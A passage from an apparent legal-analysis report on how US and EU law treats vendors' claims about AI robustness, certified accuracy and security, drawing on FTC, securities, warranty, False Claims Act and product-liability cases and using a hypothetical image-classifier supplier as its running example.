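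Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, and Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* notes that Pieces paid no penalty. Nobody has published enough information to settle who was right about the rate, so the case is useful mainly for the agreement's terms.

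If Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculates it, or hire an independent auditor, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may not make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy, testing or training data.

A severe hallucination rate as low as one per 100,000 summaries is very hard to prove by counting. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. It would also need a fixed definition of "severe" and reviewers who never missed a case.

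A smoothing certificate's permitted error, such as one false certificate in a thousand, follows from the mathematics of sampling, so the supplier can support it without finding and counting false certificates. The 62% is just a count and lacks this advantage. A buyer could also easily misread "62% certified" as meaning that 62% of attacks fail or that 38% of knives get through, but neither follows from the figure. Under the Pieces terms, the supplier would have to define certified accuracy next to the number and say how it obtained the figure.

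### How firm enforcement is in 2026

The FTC brought the IntelliVision, Evolv and accessiBe cases in the last months of the Biden administration. The Trump administration has been more sympathetic to AI companies, and in its July 2025 AI Action Plan it told the FTC to review all the agency's final orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The FTC first set aside its order against Rytr, on December 22, 2025, as described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The earlier FTC leadership had accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, and the company had agreed to stop offering the review service. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new leadership concluded that the complaint had not described a violation, because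 it gave no example of a published fake review and the tool had legitimate uses. Ferguson had argued in an earlier dissent that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

The Rytr case didn't involve false claims about Rytr's own product. In its order, the FTC wrote that companies which "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" should be held accountable, and that it would continue to hold them accountable. A vendor that treats the decision as permission to exaggerate its certified accuracy is taking a serious risk. The decision is more reassuring for a company that sells certification software, which shouldn't be liable merely because a customer might misuse the results in an advertisement.

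The Cox Media Group orders support this reading. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that their Active Listening service used AI to pick up conversations from phones and other devices and target ads based on them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists the companies bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The orders became enforceable on August 26, 2026, and last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

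The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers, through misleading marketing materials and sales pitches. The same legal theory failed against Rytr, but here the materials themselves were allegedly deceptive. So a model developer that gives resellers a brochure saying "no attacker can fool our filter" could be liable for what the resellers tell their customers. The victims were businesses, so the FTC's protection is not limited to households.

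The third development is less settled. On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a draft policy on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems and invited comments until July 31. The draft mainly concerns companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed ideological goals, including to comply with state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that this differs from earlier work, which largely concerned claims about what AI products can do.

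Part of the FTC's reasoning could still affect robustness claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the reasoning starts from how AI companies have marketed their products, as giving the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. If buyers expect that, a supplier that gives up accuracy on ordinary photos to get better certificates should probably tell them. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the network that was easier to certify lost about nine points of ordinary accuracy. The FTC hasn't suggested applying the policy to this trade-off, and suppliers may have a good defense in technical limits. But disclosure takes little effort, and the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may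 prevent deception.

People who disagree about AI regulation in general still tend to agree about false performance claims. In *Workado, LLC., FTC File No. 232-3092* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that favours strong enforcement, urged the FTC to approve the Workado order. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on the draft policy for TechFreedom, a think tank often critical of the FTC, also accepts that AI products "enjoy no exemption" from the ban on deception. He considers the IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado cases consistent with decades of FTC practice, and accepts such cases where a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about its AI.

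The arguments for FTC restraint are stronger when the agency relies on possible misuse by customers, as in Rytr, or stretches its powers to undo contracts, as Holyoak thought it did with Evolv. They don't help a vendor that wrongly claims its product "cannot be fooled by a photo" or has "62% certified accuracy", because those are express claims that someone can check.

Those who want more enforcement can fairly complain that the remedies are weak. IntelliVision, Workado and Evolv paid the FTC nothing under their orders, although Evolv risked losing some school contracts. A vendor that cares only about money might decide that an unsupported claim is worth making until the FTC notices it. However, customers and investors can also sue, and after a first order each further violation can bring a civil penalty.

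## When courts treat a security statement as a promise

Investors and customers can also sue a vendor. The vendor often responds first that its statement was puffery, which courts disregard, much as the FTC does, because no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on it. If the supplier of the weapons classifier calls it "the filter marketplaces love", a court is unlikely to award damages just because some marketplaces dislike it. The supplier can't use that defence for "62% certified accuracy", because a buyer could repeat the test and get 40%.

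### Where praise ends and fact begins

A judge deciding whether a statement is puffery considers how specific it is and whether evidence could prove it wrong. The judge also considers the audience and the surrounding text, since an engineer and a pension fund may read the same sentence differently. In a fraud case, the judge also asks what the speaker knew. Investors suing under the main US antifraud rule must show that the speaker meant to mislead them or was severely reckless about the truth.

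Two investor lawsuits over stolen data had different outcomes, although the companies described security in similarly imprecise terms. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, said that it placed "significant emphasis on maintaining a high level of security". A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in 2009, partly because a company can emphasise security and still have weaknesses. Equifax, a credit bureau, had described its network as having "advanced security, protections and redundancies", and in 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let investors challenge that description. Equifax's statement was about the security it had, rather than the emphasis it placed on security, and investors alleged that its actual security was grossly deficient.

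Context can also turn a vague slogan into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran misleading advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. "Robust AI" printed above a bar chart of certified accuracy could similarly become a factual claim.

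The words below come from investor cases. The last two rows each show a single judge drawing the line within one ruling.

| Case | Words that could not support a claim | Words that could |
|---|---|---|
| Heartland (2009) and Equifax (2019) | "significant emphasis on maintaining a high level of security" | "advanced security, protections and redundancies" |
| SolarWinds (2024) | "places a premium on the security of its products" | "complex passwords" |
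| CrowdStrike (2026) | "doesn't blue screen endpoints with failed updates" | "meets the following compliance requirements" |

The CrowdStrike investors lost anyway, because they couldn't show intent.

### Investors and the SolarWinds web page

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion's updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

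Much of the case concerned the Security Statement, a page on SolarWinds's website where the company told customers that it gave employees only the access they needed and enforced the use of complex passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they didn't need and that one password was "solarwinds123". It also quoted internal presentations in which staff described access to critical systems as "inappropriate".

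In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the fraud claims based on the Security Statement proceed. He held that investors could also read the statement because it was on a public website, although SolarWinds had argued that the page was for customers. He dismissed most of the other claims, finding that the company's general praise for its own security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts was puffery and that its risk warnings to investors were adequate. He also rejected the SEC's theory that poor password and access controls breached the rules on internal accounting controls.

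An AI vendor's equivalent of the Security Statement is the page that explains how it tests and certifies its models. Engineers often write such pages for customers, and nobody checks them as carefully as they would check an annual report. If the page says the vendor "certifies every model before release" and its release records show otherwise, an investor would have much the same argument as the SEC had.

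The SEC never had to prove its allegations. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the parties reported a settlement in principle on July 2, 2025, before any ruling on summary judgment, the stage where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The settlement was never finalized, and on November 20 the SEC dropped the case. The defendants gave up only their potential claims against the government over the litigation. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that its decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

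The 2024 ruling still stands, but its force is limited. As a trial judge's decision, it doesn't bind other judges, and it established only that the SEC's allegations could amount to fraud if they were true. Lawyers can still rely on its reasoning, because the parties cited the ruling in their *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) without asking Engelmayer to withdraw it. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC can't sue SolarWinds again over the same conduct, but it doesn't protect any other company.

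Vendors still face legal risk despite the SEC's change of direction. The agency generally has five years to seek penalties, so future commissioners could pursue a statement published today. Private investors can also sue, regardless of the SEC's priorities. A group of them had already sued SolarWinds in Texas over its security statements. Judge Robert Pitman let the case proceed in 2022, and the company settled for $26 million.

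### CrowdStrike and the problem of intent

Pitman also heard the shareholder case against CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security software runs deep inside customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by the shareholders' count. Airlines and hospitals came to a standstill, and CrowdStrike's shares fell by nearly 32% in eleven days. The shareholders, led by New York State's public pension fund, claimed the company had misled them about how it tested updates.

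Judge Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas considered fifteen statements in *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026) and found only two plausibly false or misleading. Several of the others failed because the investors had taken them out of context. After a global outage, the investors cited the chief executive's statement that "We test more than anyone else," but he had been presenting outside tests of how well Falcon stopped intruders, not discussing whether updates were checked for bugs. A model developer that boasts of its accuracy testing could similarly argue that it was not talking about adversarial examples if investors later complained about them.

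Even a precise statement may not support a claim if investors were unlikely to rely on it. In a technical blog post about data formats, a CrowdStrike engineer wrote that "we always do canary deployments of new services", meaning that the company releases them to a small group first. But CrowdStrike advertised in its annual reports that Falcon protected the entire customer base in real time. Pitman thought it implausible that a reasonable investor would rely on the blog post over the reports.

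Pitman was less convincing about the remark by CrowdStrike's president that Falcon "doesn't blue screen endpoints with failed updates", meaning that its updates don't crash customers' computers. He called this "arguably immaterial puffery", but a single crash caused by an update would disprove it. His stronger reason was that investors knew about the risk, because CrowdStrike had warned in its annual reports that the platform might contain defects "not detected until after deployment". A vendor could use a similar warning about adversarial examples to defend itself against investors, unless it already knew the danger had become real.

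The two statements that passed the test were about compliance. CrowdStrike had said that it met the requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and of a similar Defense Department programme. It argued that the government had authorised it under both, but Pitman rejected that defence because the investors alleged that CrowdStrike had obtained the authorisations by falsely certifying that it met the requirements.

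CrowdStrike had FedRAMP authorisation only at the "moderate" level, but it advertised "stringent requirements" and "some of the strictest security requirements in the world". Judge Pitman found it plausible, though "a close call", that investors would take this to mean CrowdStrike was authorised at the high level. An AI vendor that passes a basic robustness audit and describes it in similar terms could face the same argument.

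The investors still lost, because they hadn't shown strongly enough that the executives either knew the statements were false or were severely reckless in making them. They didn't allege that the executives had sold shares. A former employee had sent the two executives a video about understaffing, but Pitman found it too vague to show that they knew about inadequate testing. Evidence in a robustness case could easily be more specific. If an engineer writes to the chief executive that "the model we ship isn't the one we certified", and the website doesn't change, the company will struggle to argue that the chief executive didn't know.

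The case ended without a trial on whether CrowdStrike met the requirements it had advertised. Pitman dismissed it without prejudice, according to Mondaq's *Western District of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*, so the investors could have asked to file a better complaint. Two weeks later their lawyers told the court that they wouldn't (Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, *Lead Plaintiff's Notice of Intention Not to Amend Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Nobody appealed in time. In April 2026 shareholders also dropped a related suit against executives and directors, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026).

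### Buyers and the express warranty

A buyer who sues for breach of warranty doesn't have to prove what the seller knew. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, model sales rules that nearly every US state has enacted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Puffery, meaning the seller's opinion or praise, doesn't create a warranty.

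A description, sample or model can also create a warranty. If the supplier demonstrates a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each input, but delivers only the base classifier, the marketplace could argue that the demonstration was a promise to deliver the smoothed one.

These rules apply to goods. Courts have often treated licensed software products as goods, but they are less likely to do so for a service that runs on the supplier's own computers. A marketplace that sends its photos to a hosted filter may therefore have to rely on ordinary contract law, but it can still enforce a specific promise in the contract.

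Vendors usually disclaim in their contracts much of what they offer in their marketing. Suppose the marketplace pays $200,000 a year for the filter after reading on the supplier's website that it has 62% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The delivered model reaches only 40%, and the marketplace loses $3 million after the filter lets knives through.

The supplier will probably first point to a paragraph in capital letters disclaiming all warranties. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a general disclaimer can't cancel an express warranty in the same contract if the two can't reasonably be read as consistent. Disclaimers work much better against implied warranties, such as the basic promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

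The greater danger for the marketplace is the clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement. If the contract doesn't mention the 62%, a court may refuse to treat the website's figure as part of the bargain. A buyer relying on certified accuracy should therefore insist that the contract include the figure, with its norm, radius, test set and model version.

Even if the contract included the figure, the marketplace might recover little. Damages are usually the difference in value between the filter the supplier promised and the one it delivered. Business contracts often exclude further losses, such as the $3 million, and cap the rest at a year's fees. Under those terms, the marketplace would receive at most $200,000, less than 7% of what it lost.

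Under section 2-719, courts can set aside some of these limits if they are unconscionable, which judges rarely find between two businesses, or if the contract's only remedy has failed, for example because the seller promised to repair the product and can't. Consumers have more protection, because the code presumes that a seller can't limit damages for personal injury caused by consumer goods. Under federal law, a company that gives consumers a written warranty also can't disclaim implied warranties entirely.

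Serious misconduct can also defeat a liability cap. Delta Air Lines has said that the CrowdStrike outage cost it about $500 million and led it to cancel more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike's lawyers have argued that its liability is limited to single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of Delta's stated loss. Delta's claims include gross negligence, which a contract generally can't excuse under Georgia law. A Georgia judge let most of the case continue in May 2025, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike wins in lawsuit with shareholders over outage*. The ruling didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much Delta could recover.

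CrowdStrike defeated its shareholders' lawsuit but still had to defend a customer's lawsuit over the same update. If an AI supplier releases a retrained model without testing it, a court might consider that gross negligence, and a liability cap might not protect the supplier.

### Government customers and the False Claims Act

Selling to the US government carries a larger financial risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove that the company intended to defraud it. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

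Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about its sales to US federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities and that Illumina lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. It also alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the original lawsuit, received $1.9 million.

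The government considered Illumina's claims false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred", according to the settlement agreement quoted in Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025). This is the government's position, not a court's ruling, and nobody determined that Illumina was liable. The position is consistent with the law, though, because an agency that pays for a secure machine and receives an insecure one has a complaint as soon as it pays. Without a breach, its losses could still be smaller and harder to prove.

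A second settlement involved a false score. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. The Justice Department said the company had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with NIST's security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSECORP the true score was −142. The company didn't correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Here too, the government's case didn't depend on a breach.

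An AI supplier could easily repeat that mistake with certified accuracy. Suppose it reports 62% to a customs agency that wants to screen photos of parcels, then retrains the filter and measures 41%. If it keeps sending invoices without correcting the figure, each invoice could be a separate false claim. The engineer who ran the second test would have a financial reason to report the supplier.

The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement leads to liability only if it is material to the government's decision to pay, and it called that standard demanding. If the customs agency knows that the filter scores 41% and keeps paying, the supplier has a good argument that the difference didn't matter, but it loses that argument if it hides the result.

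Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* places Illumina in a series of such settlements under the current administration, so the SEC's retreat in SolarWinds doesn't reflect a general loss of government interest in false security claims. IAPP's *When cybersecurity becomes a compliance obligation*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the Illumina case offers private plaintiffs "a roadmap" for misrepresentation and negligence claims. The argument is more persuasive for misrepresentation, because a buyer may have overpaid for a product even if nobody ever attacked it, while negligence claims usually require actual harm.

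### How five robustness statements would probably fare

No known court ruling covers the statements below, so the table's entries are inferences from the cases and statutes above. They assume that the supplier made each statement where the audience would see it, and that the buyer's contract doesn't exclude that statement.

| Statement | Investors | Buyers | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
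| "Robust AI" | Probably puffery | Probably praise, so no warranty | Probably too vague, unless the contract defines "robust" |
| "Our AI is certified robust" | Possible fraud if executives knew that no certificate covered the product | Probably a warranty that some certificate exists, with a dispute over which kind | High risk if the agency required certification |
| "Attackers cannot fool our filter" | A factual claim, but risk warnings may defeat it | Probably a warranty, which one successful attack would breach | High risk if the supplier knew of a successful attack |
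| "We recertify every model before release" | Strong fraud claim if executives knew it was untrue | Probably a warranty, but the loss may be hard to prove | High risk if the agency required recertification and the supplier skipped it |
| "No input change below radius 1 alters a certified answer" | Probably too technical to matter, unless sales depend on it | Probably a warranty, which one counterexample would breach | High risk if the delivered model has no such certificate |

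"Robust AI" is the safest of the five statements in a private lawsuit, which unfortunately gives vendors a reason to stay vague. It is less safe with the FTC, which treated Nomad's "security-first" slogan as an implied claim about how the company developed its software.

How a court would treat "Attackers cannot fool our filter" is the hardest to predict. If investors sued, a judge who agreed with Pitman about the blue-screen remark might dismiss the statement as puffery, while another might reasonably take "cannot" literally. A buyer has a better case than an investor because the buyer only has to show that the promise was false.

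The sentence about recertification is the one most like the password claim in SolarWinds, even though it looks modest, because it describes something the company either did or didn't do, and the company's own release records show which. A supplier should publish it only if someone can stop a release that lacks certification.

The last statement omits the norm, so nobody can tell which input changes it covers. It is also too absolute for randomized smoothing, where the permitted error means that some certificates may be false even if the supplier did everything properly. A single counterexample would breach a warranty worded as "no input change". The supplier couldn't claim it was unaware of the risk, because it chose the error rate. It could better argue that so small a risk wasn't material, but that defence helps mainly against investors and the government. For a warranty, it is simpler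 to state the norm and the error rate in the promise.

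## What "state of the art" commits a vendor to

"State of the art" has two fairly precise meanings and a vague one. Machine-learning researchers use it for the best reported score on a benchmark, a shared test for comparing systems. In European law it is a standard of care, which a court can apply after something goes wrong. In advertising it is often just praise. A supplier that replaces "Robust AI" with "state-of-the-art protection" is therefore taking a risk if it expects judges to ignore the new phrase as harmless praise.

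### The best score on a benchmark

In a research paper, "state of the art" means that a method ranks first. The claim is meaningful only with a stated benchmark, norm, radius and date. The smoothed classifier that was state of the art on ImageNet in 2019 gave correct, certified answers for fewer than half of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

A "state of the art" claim can also become false even though the product hasn't changed. If a rival publishes a better score in April, the claim in a March brochure is no longer true.

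### Praise in American advertising

US courts have sometimes let companies call their products "state of the art" without liability. In 2015 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a lawsuit by MacBook buyers whose laptops' main circuit boards had failed. Apple had called the laptops "state of the art" and the "most advanced" on the market, but the judge found no misrepresentation that the buyers could sue over.

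Similar language can support a lawsuit when it describes something a court can check. In 2005 a federal judge in California treated eMachines' praise for its computers' quality as puffery, but let a buyer challenge the statement that they passed the "most stringent quality control tests". In the Equifax case described earlier, the court let investors challenge the phrase "advanced security", which is close to "state of the art". Neither ruling establishes that "state of the art" is a factual claim on its own.

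The meaning of "state of the art" could depend on an AI vendor's audience. A shop owner may hear only praise, but a machine-learning engineer will probably assume that the vendor holds a benchmark record. A vendor that sells to engineers would therefore have more trouble arguing that the phrase is too vague to be false.

### The three German levels

Legal writers have counted about forty phrases of this kind in German laws, according to DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association. DVGW credits the country's constitutional court with sorting them into three levels.

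*Kalkar Case 1* (1978) began when the owner of a farm within a mile of a nuclear reactor under construction at Kalkar sued to have the reactor's permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology. A lower court thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for this kind of reactor, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety, and it compared three ways for a law to keep up with technical progress.

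| Level | What a court looks for | A possible equivalent for an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners consider correct | Testing against well-known attacks before release |
| State of the art | What advanced methods can achieve, even if most of the industry hasn't adopted them | A certified defence, where it is practical to run one |
| State of science and technology | What the latest research shows to be necessary | Protection against every change too small to notice |

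The right-hand column is an inference, because the judges were considering reactors, not AI products. Certified defences are too rare to count as accepted rules. Whether they belong on the middle level is debatable, because Cullen and colleagues still consider the technology immature.

Accepted rules are the easiest standard to apply, but they lag behind new technology. The state-of-the-art standard removes that delay but requires judges to settle disputes between experts. The strictest standard can require precautions that aren't yet technically feasible. Under the full German decision, the authority must refuse the permit if such a precaution is necessary.

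Even the strictest level doesn't require perfect safety. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that authorities could license a reactor without being absolutely certain that no accident would happen. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it had to be.

### "Generally acknowledged" in the AI Act

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act doesn't define this phrase, which seems to combine the lowest German level with the middle one. German case law can't settle what it means, because EU judges normally give a term in EU legislation the same meaning in every member state.

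The EU's rules on medical devices are a better guide, since they use the same phrase. ISO 14971, the international standard on managing those devices' risks, explains it as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which isn't necessarily the most advanced solution. If courts read the AI Act the same way, a provider won't have to adopt a newly published method, and setting a benchmark record with a technique nobody else has tried won't be enough to satisfy Article 8.

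According to Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if an unacceptable risk remains even after it has used state-of-the-art measures. Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The Act doesn't set a minimum certified accuracy either, so a score of 62% does not by itself determine whether a system complies.

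### Data protection and the Bulgarian tax hack

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many more organisations. Article 32 requires those that handle personal data to choose security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. A state-of-the-art defence can therefore be more than a low-risk database needs.

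In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, saying she feared blackmail or even kidnapping. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary measures and wasn't responsible for a crime by outsiders. She lost in the first court, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security measures were lacking.

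Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to apply the GDPR. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) describes the resulting judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), as the first to deal specifically with those requirements. The Court of Justice held that a breach alone doesn't prove that an organisation's measures were inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not eliminate them. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, because victims' right to compensation would lose much of its value if they had to prove the opposite.

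National courts must first identify how likely and how serious the risks were, then decide whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Judges have to examine how the measures worked in practice, so good intentions carry little weight.

Suppose a clinic protects patient records with a face-recognition login, and a thief gets in by wearing specially printed glasses. The clinic could defend itself in court, but its vendor's robustness certificate would not be enough on its own, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges may not treat even an expert's report as automatically sufficient. The clinic would have to show that the login ran the certified model and explain what it had done about disguises, since a certificate for small pixel changes probably doesn't cover them. If the vendor hosts the login and handles the data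 for the clinic, it probably has its own duty under Article 32.

The clinic also couldn't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the breach. It would have to prove that it wasn't responsible in any way, for example by showing that its security failings didn't contribute to the harm. The patients might not need to show that anyone had used their records, because fear of misuse can itself count as damage, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023).

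### Liability for defective software

People injured by an AI product will soon have a stronger claim against its maker. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive's text originally gave the date as December 9, which Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) describe as a typo.

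The directive takes effect through national laws, and in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use it directly against a private company. When Lanphear and colleagues surveyed the 27 member states in September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting it into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

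Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The marketplace therefore couldn't use it to recover its $3 million. But if a burglar fooled a face-recognition door lock sold to families and injured someone inside, the injured person could sue the lock's manufacturer.

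A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm and arguably a lock, they must also consider its failure to do so. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. A burglar's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

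Courts also consider how the manufacturer presents the product, so printing "state-of-the-art protection" on the box could raise the level of safety that buyers are entitled to expect. Warnings are less effective at lowering it, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a leaflet saying that printed glasses may fool the lock wouldn't be enough.

Losing a benchmark record is less of a problem, since a better product from a rival doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

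The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the results of failed certification runs, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws. Lanphear and colleagues think this may lower the threshold and conflict with the directive.

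The manufacturer can dispute all these presumptions. But unlike the suppliers in the American disputes described earlier, it can't use a contract to cap what it owes the injured person.

### Whether published attacks defeat the defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Some lawyers call this the "state-of-the-art" defence, although the test is closer to the strictest German level than to the middle one. It considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the lock's maker couldn't plead that its engineers hadn't read the research.

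The defence should almost always fail for attacks published before the product went on sale. Researchers have written about adversarial examples since 2013, and about printed glasses that fool face recognition since 2016. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the Court of Justice held that knowledge defeats the defence only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. The court's adviser had given the example of a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, as knowledge that would not count. That exception offers AI vendors little help, because most robustness research is free online and in English.

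The outcome is less clear if the general danger was known but nobody had found the specific weakness, for example if the burglar wears glasses with a pattern that no researcher has tried. A German case from 1995 suggests that the lock's maker would still lose. A reusable bottle of mineral water had exploded and injured a child, and the bottler argued that no inspection could have found the flaw in the glass. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because the industry knew that reusable bottles could have such flaws.

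Adversarial examples are similar in that developers know their networks probably have them but can't find them all. A vendor could reply that the bottle was a single faulty item, whereas a weakness in a model affects every copy. The German court drew that distinction and reserved the defence for design flaws. Even then, a vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered a danger described in hundreds of papers.

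The defence should be more useful against a new kind of attack, at least for a while. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can send updates, and the directive refers to what people could have discovered when the product went on sale "or during the period" of control. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control, although a vendor might argue that the earlier date is enough. If courts follow the recital, a vendor that could have updated the lock after researchers published an attack in March would probably lose the defence for a burglary in June.

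A manufacturer can instead argue that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale, but that defence also fails if the manufacturer could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't.

The outcome also depends on the country. According to Lanphear and colleagues, Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany will keep it for everything except genetically engineered products.

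An AI vendor may do better by arguing that its product wasn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect it to resist every conceivable attack. Records of thorough testing and certification would support that argument, but a claim on the box that the product "cannot be fooled" would undermine it.

### A record score of 62%

Suppose the weapons filter's supplier reaches 62% certified accuracy on a public benchmark at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and nobody has reported a higher score. The supplier can call that result state of the art in the research sense if it names the benchmark, norm, radius and date. If the benchmark has 1,000 photos and the runner-up scored 60%, the supplier holds the record, but its two-point lead may be due to chance.

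The claim becomes riskier when the supplier calls its *protection* state of the art, because the model with the highest certified accuracy isn't always the best at resisting attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the easily certified network did slightly worse under attack than the one with almost no certified accuracy. Neither result measures how well a model recognizes knives in rotated photos.

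A court might dismiss "state-of-the-art protection" as puffery if the phrase appears alone on a web page. But readers could reasonably take it to mean that no rival filter protects a marketplace better if it appears next to the 62%. The supplier would need a comparison of complete products to support that claim, but it has only a benchmark score.

On this evidence, the supplier can't call its protection state of the art in the legal sense. A court would ask what good practice required for this use and whether the supplier's measures were appropriate to the risk. A rival with 55% certified accuracy could have the stronger case if it also tests rotated photos, sends uncertified photos to a human reviewer and quickly fixes the weaknesses it finds.

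## Using an outside body's certificate or seal

A supplier can ask an outside body to vouch for its product. Few buyers can test a classifier themselves, so they may trust that body's seal more than the supplier's own claims. An FTC attorney quoted in JD Supra's *FTC Challenges Privacy Self-Regulation* explained the appeal of privacy seals the same way, saying that consumers can't check a company's claims and so rely on third parties "trusted for their expertise and independence".

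A badge deserves that trust only if the buyer can find out what it is based on. The table applies six questions to the weapons filter.

| Question | An answer that tells the buyer little | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the body examine? | "The company's AI" | The filter itself, in the version customers run |
| Which criteria did it use? | "Industry best practice" | A published standard, with the attacks, norm and radius stated |
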